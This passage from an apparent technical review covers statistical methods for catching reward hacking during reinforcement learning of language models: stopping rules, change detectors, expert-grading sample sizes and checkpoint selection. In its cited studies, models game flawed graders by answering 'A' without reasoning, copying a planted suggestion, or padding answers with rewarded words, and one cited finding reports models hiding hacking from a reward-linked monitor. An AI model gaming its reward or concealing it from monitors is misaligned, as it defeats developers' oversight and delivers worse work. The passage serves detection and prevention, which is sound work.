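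*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule in a simulated computing cluster shared by many customers. Each workload had 200 jobs, and in the main test 80% of them used reinforcement learning against a learned reward. In 60% of those runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then dropped by 0.10 to 0.30. In the rest, it kept rising, with some noise. The system evaluated these reinforcement learning runs each time they progressed another 15%.

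With $k = 2$, the rule caught 99.3% of the hacking runs, and 98.3% of its stops were correct. Its false-alarm rate was 1.5%, compared with 64.5% for a rule that stopped every reinforcement learning run at a fixed point. Both rates also count other kinds of job in the denominator. Among healthy reinforcement learning runs alone, the false-alarm rate would be about 2.3% for the $k = 2$ rule and 100% for the fixed rule.

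The results depend on how noisy the evaluations are:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Correct stops | Hacking runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

With $k = 1$, the rule stopped 127 jobs (a figure caption in the paper gives 160, which would be about every reinforcement learning job in the simulation). Only about 92 jobs were hacking, so at least 35 of those 127 stops were mistakes. The rule stopped 93 jobs with $k = 2$, 57 with $k = 3$ and 2 with $k = 4$. This decline is mostly due to the schedule, since a run that peaks after 55% of its progress has few readings left.

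The rule saved more compute when evaluations were more frequent. Evaluating every 5% of a run saved 24.1% of the planned compute, compared with 9.9% when evaluating every 15% and 0.7% when evaluating every 30%. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the false-alarm rate changed with frequency, but more frequent evaluations give noise more chances to cause an alarm.

The simulation is also an unusually easy test of the rule, because its healthy runs keep rising and two falls in a row are therefore strong evidence of trouble. Real runs often level off, as Mahmoud and colleagues' strong medical run did, and two falls are then weaker evidence.

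Suppose a run is flat and its readings differ only because of independent noise. Any three successive readings can come in six equally likely orders, and one of them falls twice, so the chance of two successive falls is 1/6. A run with ten readings has eight overlapping sets of three, and 822,041 of its 3,628,800 possible orders never fall twice in a row, so a rule that halts the run after two successive falls has a 77% chance of a false alarm. With twenty readings, the chance is about 97%. Requiring three successive falls reduces the chance for ten readings to 23%, and requiring four reduces it to about 4%, but a real decline then has to continue through four more readings before the alarm.

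More accurate grades wouldn't lower these figures, because the rule uses only the direction of each change. For the same reason, it can miss a serious decline. For example, expert scores of 60, 55, 56, 50, 51 and 45 drop 15 points without falling twice in a row.

Evidence from real runs is scarce. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their work mainly lacks a test on real training records. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a hacking detector to decide when to stop real training runs of Llama2-7B. With GPT-4 as the judge, stopping this way gave better win rates than ordinary training or training with a KL penalty. This result supports stopping on a warning signal, but the signal wasn't a count of falling expert scores.

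### Adding up the changes

Cumulative-sum detection, known as CUSUM, takes the size of each change into account. If $e_t$ is the expert score at reading $t$, and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest gain per reading that would justify more training, the rule calculates

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \varepsilon - (e_t - e_{t-1})\right)$$

and halts the run when $S_t$ reaches a limit $h$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, $S_t$ is how far the score has fallen below its best value so far. For the six scores above, it goes 0, 5, 4, 10, 9, 15. With a limit of 8, the alarm comes at the fourth reading. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 2 brings it forward to the third. A positive $\varepsilon$ also halts runs that have merely stopped improving, since each flat reading adds 2 to the sum.

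The limit $h$ has to allow for noise, including the tendency of the best score so far to be too high. A practical way to set it is to simulate flat runs with the same amount of grading noise and raise $h$ until false alarms are rare enough. A higher $h$ also makes real declines slower to detect. In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review, a simple rule detects a change 60 observations late, and trying to react sooner causes a false alarm at observation 112, before the change at 500. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes Gary Lorden's proof that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal for worst-case delay as false alarms become very rare, but a run with ten or twenty readings is far from those conditions.

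Classical CUSUM also requires a statistical model of the data before and after the change. *E-detectors* (2022) developed a version that doesn't, and Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, applied it to systems that improve themselves by repeatedly rewriting a prompt or a set of instructions. In each round, the system compares a revision with the current version on the same $n$ tasks. For task $i$, $X_i$ is 1 if the revision turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The detector then in effect bets against further improvement. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it each round by

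$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 + \lambda(\varepsilon - X_i)\right]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. The stake grows when the revisions help less than $\varepsilon$. The detector starts an additional stake every round, so that early gains don't hide a later stall, and raises an alarm when any stake reaches $1/\delta$. Yin, Liu and Qi set $\delta$ to 0.05, which means a stake of 20.

The same calculation could work with expert verdicts on 100 prompts at successive checkpoints. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the stake grows about sixfold if 5 answers improve and 15 get worse, and two such readings in a row trigger an alarm. If 7 improve and 13 get worse, it takes three in a row. If 10 improve and 10 get worse, the stake shrinks to 0.81 times its previous value, so a plateau with this much variation might never trigger an alarm. Experts would also need to grade both checkpoints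 afresh for each comparison, because reusing a score that was high by chance makes the next change look like a decline.

On a question-answering benchmark, the detector stopped the system at round 4 of 40, which saved 91.6% of the tokens. Test accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 82.0% for the full run. On two other benchmarks, the detector saved 89.8% and 48.4% of the tokens, and accuracy was about one percentage point lower, which is within the margin of error. It raised no alarm on a spreadsheet benchmark where accuracy was still rising.

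On a set of mathematics problems, the system learned at round 16 to answer "A" without reasoning, because "A" was so often correct. The detector had already signaled a stop at round 8 because progress had ended. Yin, Liu and Qi note that the detector doesn't identify reward hacking. If the system had found the trick at round 3, the detector would have counted the jump in accuracy as improvement. The score in any such rule should therefore come from experts, not from the training grader.

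### The cost of looking repeatedly

Each new reading is another chance for a false alarm. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) calculated this risk for medical trials, where researchers often check the results as they accumulate. If two treatments work equally well and researchers apply the usual 5% significance test at every check, they have a 14% chance of finding a false difference over five checks, 19% over ten and 25% over twenty. To keep the overall risk at 5% over ten checks, each test has to use a level of about 1%, which means a difference has to be about 30% larger to count as significant.

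Repeated testing is a bigger problem with checkpoints than in a clinical trial, where each test reuses the earlier patients' data and the results tend to agree. If experts grade new answers at every checkpoint, the tests can be independent, and ten tests at the 5% level then have about a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Comparing every checkpoint with the same first reading lowers that chance somewhat. The simplest protection is to divide the acceptable overall risk by the number of tests, so keeping the risk to 5% across ten tests means running each at the 0.5% level.

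The risk of a false alarm doesn't have to be the same at every check. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Balmert Bonner, 2023) compares Pocock's constant limits with O'Brien-Fleming limits, which are very strict at first and end close to the usual 5%. Strict early limits seem sensible for training, because stopping far too early would have hurt Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs the most. Alpha-spending functions, a related method, let researchers change when they check, which would help when expert grades arrive late.

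O'Brien-Fleming limits can allow early checks with only a small increase in the maximum sample size. In *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding one early check raised the maximum from 500 per group to between 502 and 519. Both this figure and Pocock's table assume that the two things being compared stay the same, but the model changes between checkpoints.

Confidence sequences make a similar assumption but don't require a fixed number of checks. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines a 95% confidence sequence as a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that every one contains the true value, however long the series continues. Experts can therefore keep grading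 two saved checkpoints and stop as soon as the interval for the difference between them excludes zero. However, the intervals are wider than ordinary ones. In a standard construction for normally distributed data, they are at best about 1.55 times as wide, so the same precision requires about 2.4 times as many grades.

Change detectors often have a different guarantee, a minimum average time until a false alarm. For the detector of Yin, Liu and Qi, this average is at least $1/\delta$, or 20 rounds at their setting. This gives a single run little protection. If false alarms came at a constant rate of one in 20 readings, 62% of healthy runs with 19 readings would have at least one. Raising the alarm level from 20 to 380 would limit the chance of any false alarm in such a run to 5%. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that controlling this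 probability, instead of the average time, often makes real changes take longer to detect.

### After an alarm

The first step after an alarm is to collect new expert grades. The grades that triggered the alarm can't confirm it, because alarms tend to follow grades that are low partly by chance, and a second set will usually be higher even if the model hasn't changed. Experts should grade new answers from the current checkpoint and the best earlier one, on the same prompts and without knowing which checkpoint produced each answer. Pocock warned that showing interim results to the people running a trial can affect their later behaviour, and the same could happen with graders who know about the alarm.

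Once experts suspect a particular habit, they can check for it quite reliably. Five of the researchers behind CHERRL independently labelled 120 answers as showing no sign, a weak sign or a dominant pattern of the planted habit. They didn't know which training step the answers came from. All five agreed on 85, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring labels. Wang and colleagues recommend counting the habit at widely spaced checkpoints, then examining the period when it becomes common. Researchers who look only at the first and last checkpoints can see that something went wrong, but they can't tell when it happened.

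The new grades also help identify the cause. If false credit has grown, the grader needs repair. If the rubric verdicts are sound but the experts' overall grades have fallen, the rubric needs repair. If the new grades show no decline, training can continue.

After a confirmed decline, the developer should go back to a checkpoint from before the problem began, which may be much earlier than the alarm. Yin, Liu and Qi estimate when it began from whichever stake has grown the largest. On the question-answering benchmark, the alarm came at round 4, but they estimated that progress had stopped at round 2 and kept the version from round 1. Going back far enough is especially important with GRPO. It compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so it can reduce a bad behavior only while some of those answers still lack it. In one CHERRL run, the share of answers with the rewarded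 words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, so checkpoints 25 steps apart could miss the whole rise.

A developer can test a repaired reward before training on it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the starting model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Under the ordinary rubric reward, mentioning a specific item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. When the reward instead required whole groups of the same criteria to be met together, mentioning an item lowered the score by 0.3 points. But deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 0.8 points, a smaller change than a harmless paraphrase produced, so that repair alone would have left a serious weakness.

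When training resumes, the developer needs a new baseline reading, because the repaired grader has its own constant bias. Adding the alarm signal to the reward is also risky. Deng and colleagues point to earlier work in which models learned to hide their hacking from a monitor that affected their reward. They also cite a report that new hacks were starting to appear faster than developers could filter or fix them. A run that keeps producing new problems after each repair is a good candidate for ending.

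How sensitive the alarm should be depends on what it triggers. A false alarm that only prompts more grading wastes one batch of expert time. One that ends the run loses whatever the model would still have learned, whereas a late alarm mostly wastes compute.

Suppose 30% of runs decline and an alarm catches 90% of them. If the alarm also sounds in 77% of the other runs, which is how often ten readings with no real change would show two falls in a row, only a third of alarms are correct. Reducing false alarms to 10% of those runs raises the correct share to 79%. If a developer considers losing improvement by stopping too early twice as bad as wasting compute on a declining run, ending the run makes sense only when the chance of a real decline is above two-thirds. An alarm with the 77% false-alarm rate would then justify collecting new grades but not ending the run, while one with the 10% rate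 would justify ending it.

Experts grade slowly, so an alarm may save compute only if the run pauses while they work, and the processors can do other work in the meantime. If the alarm is probably false, it may be better to finish the run and use the new grades to help choose a checkpoint.

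## How many expert grades does it take to tell checkpoints apart?

Under typical assumptions, showing that one checkpoint is 3 points better than another takes about 1,100 expert grades, even when experts grade both on the same prompts. Picking the better of the two with an 80% chance of being right takes only about 100. Using the training grader's scores as well, corrected with expert grades, can reduce these numbers, but by less as the grader's errors become more erratic. In one experiment, verifying a small share of answers during training helped far more than verifying answers from saved checkpoints afterwards.

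### Grading the same prompts

Suppose experts score one answer from each of two checkpoints on $n$ prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores vary from answer to answer with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two checkpoints' scores on the same prompt. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

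If the checkpoints answer different prompts, their scores are uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$), and one may look better only because it got easier prompts. If they answer the same prompts, difficulty affects both scores and partly cancels out of the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired comparison wherever it is practical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models question by question. On many benchmarks, the difference between two models varied about as much as one model's score. That implies a correlation near 0.5, so pairing would halve the number of grades needed.

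To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ with a 5% significance test, experts need

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\delta^2}$$

prompts. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.03$, this comes to about 545. The next table gives the figures for other differences. Its last column is the number of shared prompts needed for the better checkpoint to get the higher average 80% of the time.

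| True difference | Detect it, separate prompts (per checkpoint) | Detect it, shared prompts | Pick the better one, shared prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9,800 | 4,900 | 440 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 1,230 | 110 |
| 3 points | 1,090 | 545 | 49 |
| 5 points | 390 | 196 | 18 |

Grading two answers to each of 545 prompts on a 26-criterion rubric requires about 28,000 verdicts. Under the same assumptions, detecting the 1.5-point HealthBench fall in Mahmoud and colleagues' weak medical run would take about 2,200 prompts, and they had 1,000. Detecting the 21-point fall in Yang and colleagues' science run would take about a dozen prompts.

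Choosing between two checkpoints takes far fewer grades than proving which is better, because a developer who has to ship one can take the one with the higher average. This rule rarely picks the wrong checkpoint when the difference is large, and a wrong pick loses little when the difference is small. The average loss is at most about 0.17 standard errors, whatever the true difference. With 100 shared prompts, the standard error is 2.5 points, so the developer loses at most about 0.4 points on average. That limit is higher with more than two candidates, and the winner's score will tend to be too high. Ending a run requires stronger evidence, particularly if the developer has checked the data repeatedly.

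### More prompts, more answers or more experts

The formula counts each prompt as one observation. Counting each verdict instead makes the result look much more precise than it is, because a vague answer tends to fail several criteria at once. If verdicts on the same answer have a correlation of only 0.1, then 7,800 verdicts on 300 answers carry about as much information as 2,200 independent ones. Related prompts, such as several questions about one patient record, cause the same problem. On a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent.

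Part of the variation in a checkpoint's average score comes from the choice of prompts, and part from which answer the model happens to write. Grading more answers to the same prompts reduces only the second part. In one of Miller's examples, with pass-or-fail scores and evenly spread difficulty, grading a second answer to every prompt cuts the variance by a third, while using the same number of grades on twice as many prompts cuts it by half. Expert time is therefore better spent on new prompts, unless each one needs an expensive new rubric.

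When the models are similar, chance in the answers can still be the larger source of noise. Sida Wang reanalysed results on 500 coding problems from two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. At a single checkpoint, the paired difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant at the 5% level. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors. Experts could similarly grade a few answers from each of several neighbouring checkpoints. That would help show whether quality has declined, but it would make a brief peak in quality harder to locate.

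If two checkpoints write exactly the same answer, its score cancels out of the difference between them, so nobody has to grade it. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate answers that makes such matches as frequent as possible. The method draws an answer from the starting model and reuses it for the trained model with a probability that depends on how likely each model is to write it. Otherwise it draws a replacement in a way that preserves each model's usual distribution of answers. On checkpoints from GRPO runs, the method reached the same precision target at 46% to 51% lower cost for generation and scoring combined. The scorers were model judges. With human experts, skipping identical answers would also remove some noise, since two experts can grade the same text differently. But a long answer is unlikely to stay the same word for word after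 hundreds of training steps, so the saving is probably largest for checkpoints close together in training.

Disagreement among experts adds further error. If one doctor grades checkpoint A and a stricter doctor grades checkpoint B, the difference in strictness looks like a difference in quality. The same expert should therefore grade both answers to a prompt. Experts will still be randomly inconsistent, and if this adds a standard deviation of 0.15 to every grade, on top of the 0.25 between answers, the number of prompts needed rises from 545 to about 940. Having two experts grade each answer reduces this to about 740 prompts but raises the total from about 1,900 grades to 3,000. Using one expert per answer therefore requires fewer grades, although a developer needs some double grading to find out how much experts disagree.

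Grading more prompts won't remove differences in taste between experts. Some experts like long answers and others don't, so they may differ in how strongly they prefer one checkpoint. If these preferences have a standard deviation of 4 points across experts, the average preference of a panel of five has a standard error of at least 1.8 points, however many prompts the panel grades.

### Correcting the grader instead of replacing it

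The training grader can score thousands of answers cheaply. A developer can use all of these scores and have experts grade a random sample of the answers to estimate the grader's average error:

$$\hat e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(e_j - g_j)$$

Here $g$ is the grader's score, $e$ is the expert's score, $N$ is the number of answers the grader scores, and $n$ is the number the experts audit. The corrected estimate is the grader's average on all $N$ answers minus the gap between the grader's and experts' averages on the $n$ audited answers. If the grader averages 0.80 on 5,000 answers, and on 100 audited answers the grader averages 0.79 and the experts average 0.55, the corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.24 = 0.56.

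This is a simple case of the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which combines a small labelled dataset with many machine predictions. Its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about how the predictions were made, but the audited answers have to be a random sample of the answers the grader scored. If experts looked only at suspicious answers, the correction would be too large.

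When the audited and unaudited answers are separate samples, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e-g)}{n}$$

The first term is close to zero when $N$ is large. The second depends on how much the grader's error varies from answer to answer, not on its average size. A grader that scored every answer exactly 39 points too high would be ideal, because one expert grade would be enough to measure the error. If expert scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the difference between expert and grader scores has one of 0.15, the corrected estimate needs only 36% as many expert grades as a plain average of expert scores. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.25, it needs the same number, and at 0.35 it needs about twice as many.

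For pass-or-fail verdicts, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a variance formula that simplifies in terms of false credit $b$ and withheld credit $c$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(e-g) = b + c - (b-c)^2$$

This figure is 0.278 for the grader that Yin and colleagues compared with human experts in finance and law, and 0.288 for GPT-4o mini at step 600 of Yang and colleagues' medical run, measured against a stronger model. The variance of a pass-or-fail verdict is at most 0.25, so in both cases the correction would have been less precise than the reference verdicts alone. For GPT-OSS-20B grading the starting model's answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical test, the figure is 0.095, low enough that the correction could meaningfully reduce the number of reference verdicts needed. These figures are for single verdicts. For whole answers, the result also depends on whether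 the grader's errors on different criteria tend to occur together.

### Limits on the saving

*PPI++* (2023) deals with bad graders by giving the grader's scores an adjustable weight, which falls toward zero when they carry little information. With the best weight and plenty of grader scores, the number of expert grades falls by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between expert and grader scores across one checkpoint's answers. A correlation of 0.5 is worth a third more expert grades, 0.7 is worth about twice as many, and 0.9 about five times as many.

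Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can beat this factor for pass-or-fail scores and uniform random sampling. They also showed that the factor can't exceed two when the judge agrees with the true scores no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In their tests on a multiple-choice benchmark and a chatbot benchmark, pass-or-fail judgments saved more than a factor of two only when strong models judged a much weaker one.

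The limit of two may not apply to rubric graders, because Dorner and colleagues make an exception for tasks where judging is much easier than doing, and finding a required fact in an answer is often easier than knowing to include it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak grader, the starting model earned about a quarter of the available credit, while the grader agreed with the panel on 83% of verdicts. The general factor still applies, though, and high agreement doesn't guarantee that fewer expert grades will be needed. If a model's answers pass 90% of the criteria, a grader that passes nearly everything will agree with experts about 90% of the time, but its verdicts will contain almost no information about which answers are worse.

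If the reference passes a quarter of all criteria, the error rates above for GPT-OSS-20B on the starting model imply an $r^2$ of about 0.56 and a saving factor of 2.3. If the reference passes 30%, GPT-4o mini's error rates at step 600 imply an $r^2$ of about 0.10 and a factor of 1.1. These are different graders, so the comparison doesn't show that one grader got worse during training. A developer still has to measure $r$ on-policy too.

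*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) derives rules of thumb from simulations. The correction is worthwhile when $r^2$ is at least 0.4, and a judge with $r^2$ below 0.2 is too poor to use. Arawjo's software doesn't report results with fewer than 15 human labels. A developer shouldn't skip the correction just because the grader agrees well with experts. In the simulations, significance tests on raw judge scores gave too many false positives, and for many measures of agreement the risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect.

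Each checkpoint in a comparison needs its own audit, and combining pairing with correction saves less than you would expect from the savings of each alone. Suppose half the variance in scores comes from prompt difficulty, which affects the expert's and the grader's scores identically, and the overall correlation between their scores is 0.7. Subtracting one checkpoint's scores from the other's removes the effect of difficulty, and the correlation between the expert's and the grader's remaining differences is only 0.4. The correction then reduces the number of prompts needed from 545 to about 460, whereas a correlation of 0.7 would have reduced it to about 280.

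### A test on 39 runs

*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Rui Wang, 2026) compared these estimates on saved checkpoints. The experiment trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to do integer arithmetic. Every prompt included a classmate's suggested answer, which was right 30% of the time. Half of the proxy reward came from a small classifier that predicted whether the answer was correct, and the other half went to any answer that matched the suggestion. A model could therefore earn at least half the maximum by always copying the suggestion. A program checked whether each answer was actually correct, so verification was instant and error-free, unlike expert grading.

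The 39 runs used different training rewards, and each had nine checkpoints, including the starting model. Wang selected one checkpoint per run in four ways. The proxy-only method took the checkpoint with the highest proxy score. The other three checked a limited number of answers and either averaged the results or used them to correct the proxy's average. They spread the checks evenly over the checkpoints or concentrated them on the leading ones. Wang repeated each of these three methods' selections 200 times. The table gives the average regret in points of accuracy.

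| Verified answers in total | Proxy only | Plain averages | Corrected estimate | Corrected, checks on the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12.88 | 6.77 | 2.83 | 3.19 |
| 128 | 12.88 | 3.70 | 1.92 | 2.05 |
| 256 | 12.88 | 2.04 | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| 512 | 12.88 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| 1,024 | 12.88 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

With 64 checks, only seven per checkpoint, the corrected estimate had less than half the regret of plain averages. It also did better than plain averages with twice as many checks. By 512 checks, the advantage was gone. Ties are a likely reason. A checkpoint with 98% accuracy gets seven out of seven 87% of the time, so plain averages often can't separate the good checkpoints, while the proxy still gives some indication of which is better. With more than a hundred checks per checkpoint, perfect scores are rare. The proxy's classifier also needed 4,096 verified answers before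 training began, so the corrected estimate required far more than 64 in total.

At every budget, concentrating the checks on the checkpoints still in contention did slightly worse than spreading them evenly. Wang had predicted the opposite before the full run. The concentrated method ran in six rounds and dropped a checkpoint once its upper confidence bound fell below the leader's lower bound. At the smallest budget, each checkpoint initially got about one check per round, which was too few to rule out many of them. The method might do better with many more checkpoints if most of them were clearly bad.

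The proxy-only method can do much worse than its average regret of 12.88 points. In three runs trained on the proxy alone, accuracy fell by 50 points from its peak to the end of training. In three others, trained on a nearly identical reward, it fell by 53 points. If the proxy picked the final checkpoint in all six runs, they account for about 8 of the 12.88 points, and regret in most of the other runs was small.

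### Spending the checks on training

Wang also used verified answers in the reward itself. The program checked a random 5% of the training answers, and the corrected reward was

$$R = \tilde Y + \frac{V}{0.05}\,(Y - \tilde Y)$$

where $\tilde Y$ is the proxy reward, $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $V$ is 1 if the program checked the answer and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer with a proxy reward of 0.9 earns 0.9 if nobody checks it and −17.1 if somebody does. Over many such answers the average is zero, which is what a wrong answer deserves. Statisticians call this a doubly robust estimate, and it is the same correction as before, applied to each reward.

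The next table compares the training methods, with accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs each.

| Reward | Answers checked | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 0 | 81.8 | 31.8 | 40.6 |
| Proxy with a tenfold KL penalty | 0 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 81.7 |
| True result if checked, otherwise proxy | 1,242 | 85.5 | 32.0 | 42.3 |
| Checked answers only | 1,288 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 90.1 |
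| Corrected reward | 1,263 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 93.8 |
| Corrected, more checks where the proxy errs most | 1,305 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 94.2 |
| Same, with the proxy recalibrated during training | 1,288 | 98.6 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
| Every answer checked | 25,600 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 96.7 |

When trained on the proxy alone, the model ended up copying the suggestion 99.7% of the time. In two of the three runs, the best checkpoint was the starting model, so even perfect selection would have gained nothing from training. About 1,300 checks during training raised final accuracy to between 96.5% and 98.2%, close to the result of checking every answer. No checkpoint from the proxy-only runs was that accurate, so checking them afterwards could not have found a comparable model.

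The result depended on how the checks were used in the reward. Training that only replaced the proxy with the true result on checked answers ended at 32.0%, because the other 95% of answers still earned the full reward for copying. Checking 20% of answers raised this only to 44.8%. Rewarding only the checked answers worked almost as well in the end as correcting the proxy, but the model learned more slowly, so the proxy's main benefit was faster learning.

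These results come from a very small model with one planted exploit, and Wang reports no significance tests for them. Replacing the program with experts would also be much harder. Each training step produced 128 answers, and experts would have to grade about six of them before each of the 200 updates. The correction multiplies each checked answer's error by 20, so it would also magnify inconsistency in the experts' grades. Periodically recalibrating the grader with batches of expert grades looks more practical, and it fits Gao and colleagues' untested prediction that fresh labels for the proxy would move the peak further out.

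Grades collected this way can also help decide when to stop training and which checkpoint to use. Checking 5% of answers yields about 160 verified answers between checkpoints, enough to estimate accuracy with a standard error of no more than 4 points. A fall from 82% to 32% would be obvious long before the end of the run.

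## What goes wrong when the best-looking checkpoint is picked from noisy scores?

The checkpoint with the highest expert score is usually not as good as its score suggests, and it may not be the best checkpoint in the run. A modest batch of fresh grades corrects the inflated score. Choosing the wrong checkpoint is harder to avoid and gives users a worse model, but the loss in quality is small when the candidates are close, so taking the highest score is often still the best a developer can do. A careful study of supervised fine-tuning found no clear benefit from choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy over keeping the last one, but keeping the last checkpoint is much riskier in reinforcement learning against a flawed grader.

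### The size of the overstatement

Suppose nine checkpoints are equally good, with a true expert score of 60, and experts measure each with a standard error of 2 points. Each measured score is 60 plus an error, so the highest measured score is 60 plus the largest of nine errors. It falls below 60 only if all nine errors are negative, which happens once in 512 runs. For $k$ independent errors from a bell curve with standard error $\sigma$, the largest averages

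$$\kappa_k\,\sigma, \qquad \kappa_k = k\int x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of it below $x$. The integral adds up the chances that one error lands at $x$ while the other $k-1$ fall below it. For nine checkpoints $\kappa_9$ is 1.49, so the highest score overstates the true score by about 3 points on average, an effect called the winner's curse.

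| Equally good candidates | Average overstatement, in standard errors | With a standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 3.0 |
| 19 | 1.84 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 4.1 |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, but it is proportional to the standard error, so reducing it from 3 points to 1 takes about nine times as many grades. Grading all the checkpoints on the same prompts also helps. If the checkpoints' errors then have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement for nine checkpoints drops to 2.1 points.

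Public leaderboards have the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined a snapshot of 173 models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks. They estimated that the 79.2% score shared by the top two models was 0.9 points too high. During 2025 the top score rose 13 times, 7 of them by less than 0.9 points.

### An inflated score is not always a wrong choice

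If nine checkpoints are equally good, users lose nothing whichever one the developer picks, but a reported score of 63 is wrong by 3 points.

Now suppose one checkpoint has a true score of 63 and the other eight have 60. With independent errors and the same standard error of 2, the best checkpoint gets the highest measured score only 53% of the time. Picking the highest score gives an average regret of 1.4 points, about half the 2.7 points from picking at random. The chosen checkpoint's measured score averages 63.9 and its true score 61.6, so the reported score is still 2.3 points too high on average.

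Correcting the scores wouldn't have improved the choice. If true scores vary between checkpoints with variance $s^2$ and the errors have variance $e^2$, the best estimate for checkpoint $i$ pulls its measured score $m_i$ toward the average $\bar m$:

$$\bar m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(m_i - \bar m)$$

With $s = 1.5$, $e = 2$ and an average of 60, a leading score of 64 shrinks to 61.4. Every other score shrinks toward 60 by the same fraction, so the order doesn't change. This holds when every checkpoint has the same number of expert grades and nothing else is known about them. If some have far fewer grades, their scores shrink more and the order can change.

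Prior knowledge can also justify favoring a default. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies systems that propose changes to their own instructions and keep those that score better. If proposed changes have an average true effect of $\mu$, and the measurement errors are independent, the best rule is to accept a change only when its measured gain exceeds $-\mu e^2/s^2$. A developer who keeps the last checkpoint by default could use the same rule. If past runs suggest that the alternatives are 1 point worse on average, and $s$ and $e$ are the same as before, an alternative should replace the last checkpoint only if its measured lead exceeds about 1.8 points.

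### What selection gained in supervised fine-tuning

Whether such a default is sensible depends on how good the last checkpoint usually is. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) tested this for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The main analysis used 60 finished runs on mathematics, most with 10 or 11 checkpoints, and models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. For each run, the study chose a checkpoint using 32 to about 310 validation examples, then measured its accuracy on separate test questions. It repeated the choice with 200 random orderings of the validation examples so that the results wouldn't depend on one lucky subset.

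They compared three ways to choose a checkpoint. The first picked the checkpoint whose generated answers were most often correct. The second picked the one that most often agreed with the most common answer among all the checkpoints, which required no reference answers. The third picked the one with the lowest validation loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the reference answers. The table gives the average gain in test accuracy, in percentage points, over keeping the last checkpoint.

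| Validation examples | Correct answers | Agreement | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.31 | −0.14 | −0.75 |
| 64 | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.74 |
| 128 | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| 256 | −0.07 | +0.09 | −0.69 |
| All (305–313) | +0.01 | +0.15 | −0.70 |

Selecting a checkpoint by correct answers on the full set of examples scored 0.32 points higher than using only 32 examples and 0.71 points higher than selecting by validation loss. Both improvements were statistically clear, but the result was only 0.01 points better than keeping the last checkpoint. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.33 to +0.35, so a small benefit or a small loss is still possible.

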